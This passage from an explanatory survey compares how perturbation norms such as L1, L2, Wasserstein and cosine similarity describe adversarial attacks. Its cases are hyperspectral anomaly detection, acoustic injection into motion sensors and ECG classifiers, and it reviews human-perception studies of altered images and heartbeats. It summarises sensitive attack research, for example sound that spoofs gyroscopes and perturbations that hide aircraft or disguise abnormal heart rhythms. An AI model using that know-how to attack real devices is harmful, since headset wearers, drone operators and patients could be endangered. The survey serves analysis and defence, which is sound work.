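The three norms are inconsistent if they use the same scale. If 1,896 numbers change by at most 0.01 each, the L2 norm is at most 0.44. If the count refers to pixels with 20 numbers each, the limit is about 1.9. The reported L2 norms exceed both limits, so either they use a different scale or the changes exceeded the budget, which no step in the printed algorithm enforces. The comparison between attacks may still be fair, but the figures don't show how small the changes were.

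Specialists had labelled the brain images with the help of a program called Spectral Angle Mapper and checked them against tissue samples, but the spectral angle was not used to limit, detect or describe these attacks. It would have been informative, because a plot of one attacked cancer pixel shows its spectrum moving towards that of normal tissue. The pixel's angles to the typical cancer and normal spectra would measure this movement. They would have to be calculated from the original bands, because directions have a different meaning in the 20 combinations of bands that the classifiers used.

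### Hiding objects from anomaly detectors

In *Anti-Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection*, Lin, Young and Benediktsson (2026) looked for a single perturbation that would hide objects, such as aircraft at an airport, from many detectors at once. These detectors search for pixels unlike their surroundings. Their method keeps the L2 norm of the perturbation small and uses an L1 penalty on differences between neighbouring values to keep it smooth, so that denoising software doesn't erase it.

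The program also reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels in the altered image. Lin and colleagues chose L2 over L1 for this because L1 doesn't penalise concentrating the differences in one place, which allows a sharp edge that a detector could find.

A large perturbation could still have little effect. Lin and colleagues added random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 decibels, so its L2 norm was about 71% of the image's. This noise had little effect on the detector they tried, even though it turned the image vector by about 35 degrees.

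They scored the designed perturbation by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous pixel above a random background pixel. In each scene, they examined the detector that did best on the clean image. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to below 0.8 in one airport scene and from 0.99 to about 0.7 on a university campus. In an urban scene it fell from 0.99 to 0.87, a relative loss of 12%, less than the roughly 15% that Lin and colleagues consider sufficient.

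Lin and colleagues do not use the spectral angle to shape the perturbation or to compute this score. They added the perturbation to recorded images, although they envisage transmitting it from the ground towards a passing aircraft. Their L2 norm therefore measures a change to the data, and they have not shown that a transmitter could produce that change in a real camera.

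## Perturbations measured in physical attacks on motion sensors

An attacker outside the device has much less control over the readings than a program that attacks a stored recording, which can set each reading separately. The accelerometers and gyroscopes in phones, drones and headsets contain tiny masses on springs, and some sounds shake these masses so that the sensor registers motion that isn't happening.

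### Waves in the readings

A steady tone adds a wave to a motion sensor's readings. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), a gyroscope exposed to such a tone reports a rotation that swings between positive and negative. The sensor samples much less often than the sound vibrates, so the wave in the readings is far slower than the sound and can look almost constant.

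An amplitude, a frequency and a phase describe the wave on each axis, whereas a program attacking a stored window of 768 readings can change each reading independently. If the amplitude is A and the window of n readings covers many cycles, the L1 norm is about 0.64nA and the L2 norm is about 0.71A√n, so the effective support is about 0.81n. A steady tone changes most readings on any axis it affects, unlike the isolated spikes that an attack with an L1 budget might produce.

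The disturbance can still be concentrated on one axis. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) studied the gimbals that keep a drone's camera steady by reacting to gyroscope readings. For one tone, the camera's turning rate rose with signal strength about ten times as steeply on the yaw axis (left and right) as on the other two, with slopes of 2.63, 0.27 and 0.27. These slopes give an effective support of 1.4 out of 3. Because each response was almost exactly proportional to the signal, a stronger signal raised the L1 and L2 norms of the motion but hardly changed its balance between axes. The researchers recorded the camera's motion with a separate sensor, so these figures do not describe the gimbal's own readings.

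### Readings from a headset

In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the motion readings of a HoloLens 2 mixed-reality headset while it stood still near a speaker. Sound changed the standard deviation of the readings more than their mean. The researchers fitted the disturbed readings with a Gaussian mixture, which describes how often each value occurs as a weighted sum of bell curves.

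If the sound changes the readings by an amount with mean m and standard deviation s, the squared L2 norm of the perturbation over n readings is about n(m² + s²). The mean and standard deviation don't determine the L1 norm, which also depends on the shape of the distribution.

Huang and colleagues then simulated the effect on ORB-SLAM3, a program that estimates a device's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images and motion readings. They left the images unchanged and added values from the mixture to the motion readings. For the accelerometer, they fixed the standard deviation at 0.1 and raised the mean from 0 to 6.1 metres per second squared, a range based on their own measurements and earlier work. The estimated position was wrong by at most 0.5 metres up to that limit, but above it the program lost track and reset the pose to the starting point.

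Constant biases did more damage than the mixture, even at smaller sizes. On a recording of a walk of about 4 metres, a bias of 2.1 on one axis left the final position about 1.1 metres off, and a bias of 4.1 left it 1.8 metres off. The difference from the mixture can't be due to size, because a spread of 0.1 adds almost nothing to the L2 norm. It may be due to sign, because the paper labels the mixture results by the absolute value of the mean. The added values may therefore have included shifts in both directions, which would partly cancel. Changing the signs of the added values would not change their L1 or L2 norm.

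The direction of the bias also did not reliably predict the direction of the error. For example, a bias along the forward axis moved the estimated position up or down, probably because the program combines the readings with the images in a complicated way.

The limit of 6.1 was measured with one program on a simple recording. Huang and colleagues also tested ILLIXR, a research system with different pose software, on a more complex recording. A constant bias of 1 shifted the estimated path, and a bias of 2 made the estimated position drift without bound. ILLIXR therefore failed at an L2 norm per reading about a third of the first program's limit.

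No one has shown that a real headset fails at either value. When the researchers put the HoloLens on a remote-controlled car and played a tone as it moved, the headset's position jumped back to the start in more than 90% of trials. Sound had no visible effect on the pose of a stationary headset, although it had clearly disturbed a stationary headset's sensor readings in the earlier recordings. Huang and colleagues suggest that a stationary headset can filter out the disturbance as noise. They also consider a constant bias difficult to produce in practice, which makes the simulations that use one less realistic.

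### Apparent tilt

An accelerometer measures gravity together with the device's own acceleration, as *Inertial Human Motion Capture* (2026) explains. Software that uses it to find which way is down usually treats all the measured acceleration as gravity, according to *On the effects of angular acceleration in orientation estimation* (2025). A false sideways acceleration therefore appears as a tilt.

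As an illustration, the table applies the biases from the simulations to a device that lies flat and reads (0, 0, 9.8). The resulting values are not results of the headset study.

| Bias | L1 and L2 per time step | Apparent tilt | Cosine similarity | Length of altered reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 on a horizontal axis | 6.1 | 32° | 0.85 | 11.5 |
| 6.1 along gravity | 6.1 | 0° | 1 | 15.9 |
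| 2 on a horizontal axis | 2 | 11.5° | 0.98 | 10.0 |

The tilt in the first row is the angle whose tangent is 6.1/9.8. Over a window of 128 time steps, the first two biases both have an L1 norm of 781 and an L2 norm of 69, so neither norm distinguishes them. The angle and the length do distinguish them, as with the smaller accelerometer changes of equal L2 norm earlier. ORB-SLAM3 also uses a gyroscope and a camera, so its estimate of the tilt could be wrong by much less than 32 degrees.

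Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-kernel Correntropy-based Orientation Estimation of IMUs*, note that several standard methods scale each accelerometer reading to a fixed length to reduce the effect of disturbances. This discards the reading's original length, so a bias along gravity has no effect on the estimated tilt of a flat, stationary device, but the sideways bias still changes the estimate by 32 degrees. For these methods, cosine similarity describes the harm better than the L1 or L2 norm.

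Researchers who work with motion sensors sometimes report the L2 norm of a vector's error along with the difference in length and the angle. *Novel IMU-based Adaptive Estimator of the Center of Rotation of Joints* (2024) reports all three for its estimate of the vector from a sensor to a joint. The L2 norm combines errors in length and angle. Errors in angular acceleration mainly affect the length, while errors in the measured acceleration and turning rate mainly affect the angle.

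### Measuring errors in orientation

The angle between the true and estimated gravity directions measures tilt but doesn't detect rotation about the vertical. If someone turns a phone by 90 degrees on a table, its accelerometer reads (0, 0, 9.8) before and after. *Global Attitude Estimation using Single Direction Measurements* describes the general problem that one measured direction always leaves one angle of the orientation unknown.

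Errors in rotation about the vertical don't matter for some purposes, and *Neural Networks Versus Conventional Filters for Inertial-Sensor-based Attitude Estimation* (2020) counts an estimate as perfect if it has no other error. A headset that had turned the virtual room by 90 degrees about the vertical would pass that test, so a headset needs a measure of the full rotation.

Software often stores an orientation as a unit quaternion, a list of four numbers with an L2 norm of 1. A rotation by an angle α about an axis u has the quaternion

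(cos(α/2), u₁ sin(α/2), u₂ sin(α/2), u₃ sin(α/2))

where u has length 1. To compare two orientations, we find the quaternion of the rotation that turns one into the other and take its first number, w. The angle between the orientations, as given in *Adaptive Covariance and Quaternion-Focused Hybrid Error-State EKF/UKF for Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2025), is

2 arccos(abs(w))

The number w is also the dot product of the two original quaternions, which equals their cosine similarity because both have length 1. The formula needs the absolute value because a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation. Without it, the formula could give a full turn between two identical orientations. The L2 distance between the quaternions has the same problem, since it can be 2 when the rotation is zero.

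| Error in orientation | Angle between gravity directions | Quaternion angle |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt of 32° | 32° | 32° |
| Turn of 90° about the vertical | 0° | 90° |
| Both | 32° | 94° |

In the last row, w is cos 16° × cos 45°, or about 0.68. The two angles don't simply add, because the rotations are about perpendicular axes.

### Small gyroscope errors that add up

Software calculates how far a device has turned by multiplying each gyroscope reading by the time between readings and adding up the results. Even a tiny error in each reading therefore adds up to a growing error in the calculated angle if it always has the same sign.

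Suppose a gyroscope samples 50 times a second and software divides the output into windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds. The table compares three disturbances to rotation about one fixed axis.

| Disturbance | L2 norm in one window | Error in angle after one window | Error after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.01 radians per second | 0.11 | 1.5° | 34° |
| Alternating between +0.01 and −0.01 | 0.11 | 0° | 0° |
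| 5-hertz wave with an amplitude of 1 | 8.0 | At most 3.7° | At most 3.7° |

The wave has about 70 times the L2 norm of the constant bias but causes about a tenth as much error after a minute. The constant bias has the same small norm in every window, so a detector that examines windows one at a time misses the growing error. The L1 norm has the same weakness. A norm over the whole minute wouldn't distinguish the first two rows either, because norms ignore signs.

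Low-cost gyroscopes have slowly changing biases even without an attack, according to *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026). An accelerometer can use gravity to correct the resulting errors in tilt, but not in heading, the rotation about the vertical. In simulations with only an accelerometer and a gyroscope, *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) found that the tilt stayed accurate while the heading drifted. A magnetometer can correct the heading, but *MagShield* (2025) notes that nearby magnetic interference mainly causes heading errors.

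Cosine similarity can miss an error that accumulates. *HeadIO* (2026), which studies ordinary errors in head-mounted devices, traces a systematic heading error to the gyroscope's scale factor, which makes readings too large or too small by a constant proportion. If every reading is 1% too large, the clean and altered readings have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, but each full turn adds 3.6 degrees of error, though errors from turns in opposite directions cancel. In the study, correcting the heading every 30 seconds gave almost the same accuracy as knowing the true orientation.

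An orientation error can also cause harm after the interference has stopped. If an estimate is wrong by 1 degree, software counts 0.17 metres per second squared of gravity as sideways acceleration. Without correction from a camera or another sensor, the estimated position would be about 8.6 metres off after ten seconds, even if every reading in that time was clean. Huang and colleagues saw similar delayed growth in ILLIXR when they disturbed only a tenth of a recording at a time. The position estimate stayed normal during the disturbance but failed later.

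### How the frequency of a disturbance affects position

A wave with amplitude A and frequency f in a gyroscope's readings makes the summed angle swing over a range of A/(πf), so at a given amplitude, a slower wave produces a larger swing. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, measured the strongest disturbance that sound produced in each of six gyroscope models. The amplitudes ranged from 22.6 to 143.9 degrees per second. The wave with the largest amplitude had a frequency of 129 hertz, so it would swing the angle over only 0.35 degrees. Another model's wave had an amplitude of 100.8 degrees per second at 0.9 hertz, which would swing the angle over about 36 degrees. Over a long window, this slower wave has the smaller norm but about a hundred times the effect on the angle.

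Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in *False Reality* whether the frequency of a disturbance also affects the estimated position. They added oscillating disturbances to the gyroscope readings in public datasets and ran three programs that combine camera and motion data. The table gives the mean position error in metres for some of their tests.

| Program | No disturbance | 5 Hz, amplitude 0.2 | 5 Hz, amplitude 1 | 20 Hz, amplitude 1 | 75 Hz, amplitude 1 |
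|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM | 0.149 | 0.404 | 0.300 | 0.154 | 0.168 |
| VINS-Mono | 0.168 | 0.517 | 0.831 | 0.279 | 0.288 |
| Kimera-VIO | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.122 |

The three disturbances with an amplitude of 1 have about the same L2 norm in any one recording, but VINS-Mono's error was about three times as large at 5 hertz as at 20 hertz. For ORB-SLAM, increasing the amplitude from 0.2 to 1 at 5 hertz makes the L1 and L2 norms five times larger, but the error fell from 0.404 to 0.300 metres.

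The evidence from Kimera-VIO is weaker. Its error was nearly as large at 20 hertz as at 5 hertz, and in several tests it did better with a disturbance than without one, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between runs.

The absolute figures may also be unreliable, because in nearly every row of the paper's table the root mean square error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is impossible if both describe the same errors. The first two programs used data with 100 readings a second, too few to represent a 75-hertz wave. It would appear in the readings as a 25-hertz wave, so for these programs the 75-hertz column doesn't test a much higher frequency than the 20-hertz column.

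Jiang and colleagues also tested real virtual-reality headsets. Sound made one headset's reported position slide backwards at about 0.25 metres per second, and the attack succeeded in 68 of 80 trials on four devices. In trials with people, wearers walked an average of 0.6 metres past the safety boundary. One of the four devices was a Meta Quest 3, in which Huang and colleagues had found no obvious change in the readings, so a headset that withstands one test may still be vulnerable in another. Jiang and colleagues don't pair the position errors on real headsets with L1 or L2 norms of the readings, so only the simulations relate the size of a perturbation to the harm it causes.

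Small differences in timing can matter as much as frequency. Jeong and colleagues simulated a drone whose gyroscope readings contained a 100-hertz wave with an amplitude of about 230 degrees per second. When the simulation ran entirely in software, the drone kept hovering because its filter removed most disturbances above 30 hertz and its controls responded only to disturbances below about 5 hertz. In the same test with a real flight-control board, the simulated drone crashed.

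The board took readings at irregular intervals, which averaged 4 milliseconds with a standard deviation of about 0.46 milliseconds. This irregularity spread the wave over many frequencies, including those that affected the controls. It changed the timing of the samples but not the wave's amplitude, so the L1 and L2 norms of the raw disturbance would have been nearly the same in both tests.

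## Studies of what people notice

Attack papers often justify a small limit on the norm of a change by assuming that people won't notice changes below it. A norm is a good substitute for human judgement only if every changed input within the limit looks like the original and every changed input that looks like the original is within the limit. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested the first condition on people and cited earlier work against the second.

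### Labelling altered images

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online, 201 for a study of L0 and 99 each for L2 and L-infinity. Each person saw 25 small images and chose the best of ten labels for each one. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw images altered to fool only a classifier. A third group saw images altered by about the same norm to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

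| Limit | Images | Unaltered | Meant to fool the classifier | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 | Small colour photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | Small colour photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers edited the digits by hand, changing about 35 of 784 pixels on average, enough to turn one digit into another. A program altered the photographs so that they scored low on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. In the L2 study, the program started the attack from a version with low SSIM, and in the L-infinity study, it lowered the SSIM after each step.

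People labelled the images with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 less accurately than the images with an L2 norm of 6, even though an L-infinity norm of 0.1 on these photographs allows an L2 norm of at most 5.5. A higher L2 norm therefore did not mean a more confusing picture, although the two studies used different photographs and participants.

The evidence against the second condition comes from rotating and shifting images slightly. A horse still looks like a horse afterwards, but nearly every pixel value changes. In Sharif and colleagues' two examples, the L2 norm of the change is at least 15.8, far above the limit of 6.

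The results don't show that ordinary attacks usually mislead people, because the third group saw images designed to do so. A lower limit might also have prevented the confusion. The task measured whether a change altered the meaning of an image, not whether anyone noticed it, since a person can notice that a photograph is full of noise and still label it correctly. Neither this study nor the later ones described below tested L1 or cosine similarity as limits.

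### Picture studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies test directly whether people can spot an attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who knew that some images were altered flagged 42% of the altered ones at an L-infinity budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that 26 volunteers who saw original and altered face photographs side by side did no better than chance at a budget of 4/255.

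The 2026 paper also compared four attacks with the same L-infinity limit of 16. Ten people looked at 40 altered images, believing that exactly half were altered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick 20, the average would have been 50% however visible the changes were. The percentages therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice them. The ranking is still good evidence that changes with the same L-infinity limit can differ greatly in visibility.

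A change confined to a small area can be easy or hard to see. *IAP* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which alter one region of an image, on 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants identified the altered image in 94.5% of pairs with an ordinary patch, but in 4.2% when a program had chosen the patch's position and contents to make it hard to see.

The most careful of these studies tested attacks that recolour an image or redraw it with an image generator, with no limit on the norm of the change. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate real and altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They point out that a small study can easily miss a difference in ratings, so finding none doesn't prove that none exists. They therefore counted an attack as imperceptible only if the data ruled out a gap of more than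 0.2 between the average ratings of real and altered photographs. None of the six attacks met this standard. Images from the closest one averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment.

### Heartbeats drawn as curves

Image studies are a poor guide to what people notice in signals, because people see a signal as a curve. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) drew the same two lists of numbers as greyscale strips and as curves, and the differences stood out more in the curves. They studied electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and proposed measuring a perturbation's smoothness by the variance of δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁, the change in the perturbation from one step to the next. This variance is zero for a constant offset or a steady drift, however large.

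For each of 600 recordings, five online workers saw the original and two altered versions, and chose the version that looked closer to the original. One version came from an attack that minimised the smoothness measure and the other from an attack that minimised L2. A majority of the workers chose the smooth version for 81% of the recordings. The change in the smooth version probably had the larger L2 norm, since only the other attack minimised L2.

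Three cardiologists also diagnosed 48 ECGs, 36 of them altered, and gave every altered one the same diagnosis as its original. They relied on the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys. The attacks did not need to be invisible, because the cardiologists thought instrument noise might have caused the changes they saw.

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) asked two specialists to pick out the altered ECG in each pair. The specialists were right 95% of the time for a standard attack, which left square steps in the curve, and 62% of the time for an attack that averaged the perturbation over neighbouring time steps. Two people guessing on 100 pairs each would average 50% and would reach 62% less than once in a thousand tries, so the result does not support the paper's description of the smoothed ECGs as indistinguishable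 from the originals. Averaging also shrinks a jagged perturbation, so part of the drop in detection may be due to the smaller size of the change.

### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance treats a signal as heaps of earth, one per time step, and measures the work needed to turn one signal into another. Work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. For two single-channel signals with the same total, it equals

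W = abs(δ₁) + abs(δ₁ + δ₂) + … + abs(δ₁ + … + δₙ)

| Change | L1 | L2 | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse of height 2 moved one step | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Pulse of height 2 moved ten steps | 4 | 2.8 | 20 |
| Alternating +0.1 and −0.1 over 128 steps | 12.8 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| Constant +0.1 over 128 steps | 12.8 | 1.13 | 826 |

Wasserstein distance is small for short delays and jitter but large for a constant offset. The offset in the last row changes the signal's total, so the distance no longer describes moving earth from one shape to another, though a program can still apply the formula. Unlike dynamic time warping, Wasserstein distance increases as a pulse moves further.

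In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) used Wasserstein distance to limit attacks on ECGs and argued that it matches human perception better than the usual norms. They supported this with a few plots but didn't test it with readers. In one plot, two altered heartbeats have the same Wasserstein distance of 0.99 from the original, but the one made with an added limit on its largest change looks closer, so Wasserstein distance doesn't fully describe what people see.

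Jack Wessell, an undergraduate in the same research group at Emory University, tested the idea on medical readers. In *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), he introduces Wasserstein distance with two similar-looking curves. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.25, while the L2 norm of their difference is 2.45 and the L1 norm is 24.0. He takes the small value as a sign that Wasserstein distance captures the similarity better.

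A constant gap of 0.25 over 96 readings would give these three numbers, and heartbeats in one of his datasets have 96 readings. The L1 norm is 96 × 0.25 = 24, and the L2 norm is √96 × 0.25 = 2.45. The mean absolute change is also 0.25, so L1 is nearly a hundred times larger only because it adds the changes instead of averaging them. The example doesn't show that Wasserstein distance is less sensitive than L1 to any kind of change.

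The formula above, which also appears in the thesis, would give 1,164 for this gap. A different version of Wasserstein distance does give 0.25. It sorts each signal's readings by size and averages the differences between the two sorted lists. That version ignores time, so the distance between a heartbeat and the same heartbeat played backwards would be zero. If Wessell's software used it, we can learn little from his results about the version that gives small distances for short delays.

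### Six medical readers

Wessell used Carlini and Wagner's method, which minimises D + c·f, where D is the altered heartbeat's distance from the original, f measures how far the classifier is from giving the chosen wrong answer, and c is a weight. He tried setting D to L2, L-infinity, Wasserstein distance and a mixture, (1 − α) · L2 + α · Wasserstein. He attacked four kinds of neural network on three ECG datasets.

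Most of the attacks could reach a success rate of 100%. A simple fully connected network was the hardest to attack. On one dataset, the Wasserstein attack reached a success rate of about 90% against it, the L2 attack about 80% and the L-infinity attack about 70%. Wasserstein attacks also succeeded with smaller values of c, which Wessell could not explain. This was probably because his Wasserstein values were numerically small, so f needed less weight to outweigh them.

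The searches did not always find the smallest change. Against one network, the mixed attack with α = 0.75 had an average L2 figure of 0.006, while the attack meant to minimise L2 averaged 0.023. Differences between the altered heartbeats may therefore reflect both the distance used and how well each search worked.

For the reader study, Wessell mostly chose attacks with success rates of 90% to 95%, to avoid needlessly large changes. Six medical professionals with ECG experience judged whether each of 219 single heartbeats, 13 of them natural, was natural or computer-generated.

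| Distance used in the attack | Judged natural | Share |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 72 of 180 | 40% |
| L-infinity | 75 of 174 | 43% |
| Mixture, α = 0.1 | 76 of 180 | 42% |
| Mixture, α = 0.25 | 77 of 174 | 44% |
| Mixture, α = 0.75 | 78 of 180 | 43% |
| Mixture, α = 0.9 | 81 of 180 | 45% |
| Wasserstein | 77 of 168 | 46% |
| No attack | 40 of 78 | 51% |

Wasserstein attacks fooled the readers most often and L2 attacks least often, but none of the differences Wessell tested was statistically significant. He writes that the confidence that L2 and Wasserstein differ is only 0.2. That figure is almost certainly a p-value, because recalculating from his averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of 0.19. If the two kinds of attack were equally convincing, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

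The same figures are consistent with a true gap anywhere from 3 percentage points in favour of L2 to 15 in favour of Wasserstein. By Fazlija and colleagues' reasoning, the study therefore doesn't show that the two are equally noticeable either. Wessell would have needed about 130 heartbeats per attack, instead of about 30, to reliably detect a gap of 6 points.

More heartbeats might not have helped, because the readers called natural heartbeats natural only 51% of the time. One reader told Wessell that physicians have very little experience with single-heartbeat readings. In the study by Han and colleagues, specialists spotted 95% of the standard attacks, but they had full recordings of at least nine seconds and could compare each altered recording with its original. Wessell recommends that future studies use full recordings and let readers compare them with the originals.

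### Measures that learn from human judgements

No simple norm matches human judgement, so some researchers use a measure trained on human judgements. The best known, LPIPS, passes two images through a neural network and takes a weighted sum of the squared differences between the network's internal values for each. Its designers chose the weights to match people's judgements of which of two distorted images was closer to an original.

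Adversarial changes can also fool the network inside LPIPS. The German organisation appliedAI tested this by attacking an image classifier called VGG-16, then adding the same perturbations to different photographs as a control. The attacks fooled the classifier on 99% of images, while the controls fooled it on 7%. The two sets looked similar, but when LPIPS used VGG-16 internally, it generally gave the attacked images larger distances from their originals than it gave the controls.

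When LPIPS used two other networks, the effect nearly disappeared for attacks with an L-infinity limit but remained for attacks with a Wasserstein limit. LPIPS is therefore unsuitable for deciding which kind of attack is less visible, and appliedAI concludes that surveys of people are still necessary. The control isn't perfect, since a perturbation may be easier to see on a photograph it wasn't made for.

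SSIM doesn't use a neural network, so it avoids this problem, but it has others. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between a horse and its slightly rotated copy, but 0.89 between pictures of two different animals. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 automatic measures with people's ratings, and even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3. They also combined eight measures into a single score, which ranked one recolouring attack first, although people gave its images the lowest ratings.

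### When it matters whether anyone notices

A person's judgement limits an attacker only if that person sees the data in time and can act on it. Sharif and colleagues give the example of airport staff, who can stop a disguised traveller. A clinician who reads an ECG before prescribing treatment is in a similar position, so the right test there is whether clinicians would change the diagnosis or question the recording.

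Han and colleagues note that wearable devices produce far too many ECGs for clinicians to analyse. If clinicians read only the recordings that software flags as abnormal, they will not see a dangerous rhythm that an attack has made pass as normal, however crude the change looks.

People may also notice the effect of an attack without seeing the readings. A headset wearer never looks at the gyroscope's output but may well notice the virtual room sliding sideways. As the gyroscope examples showed, a norm of the readings is a poor predictor of whether people will notice such effects.

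On most industrial channels nobody looks at individual readings, so an attacker is limited by the sensor's range, the physics of the equipment and whatever detector is running. These limits can allow changes that a person would notice. The cosine test that Zhu and colleagues proposed for power grids could accept readings that differ from the prediction by over 20% of the prediction's length, which would be obvious on many plots. However, a chi-square test on a precise meter can detect an error too small to see on a screen.
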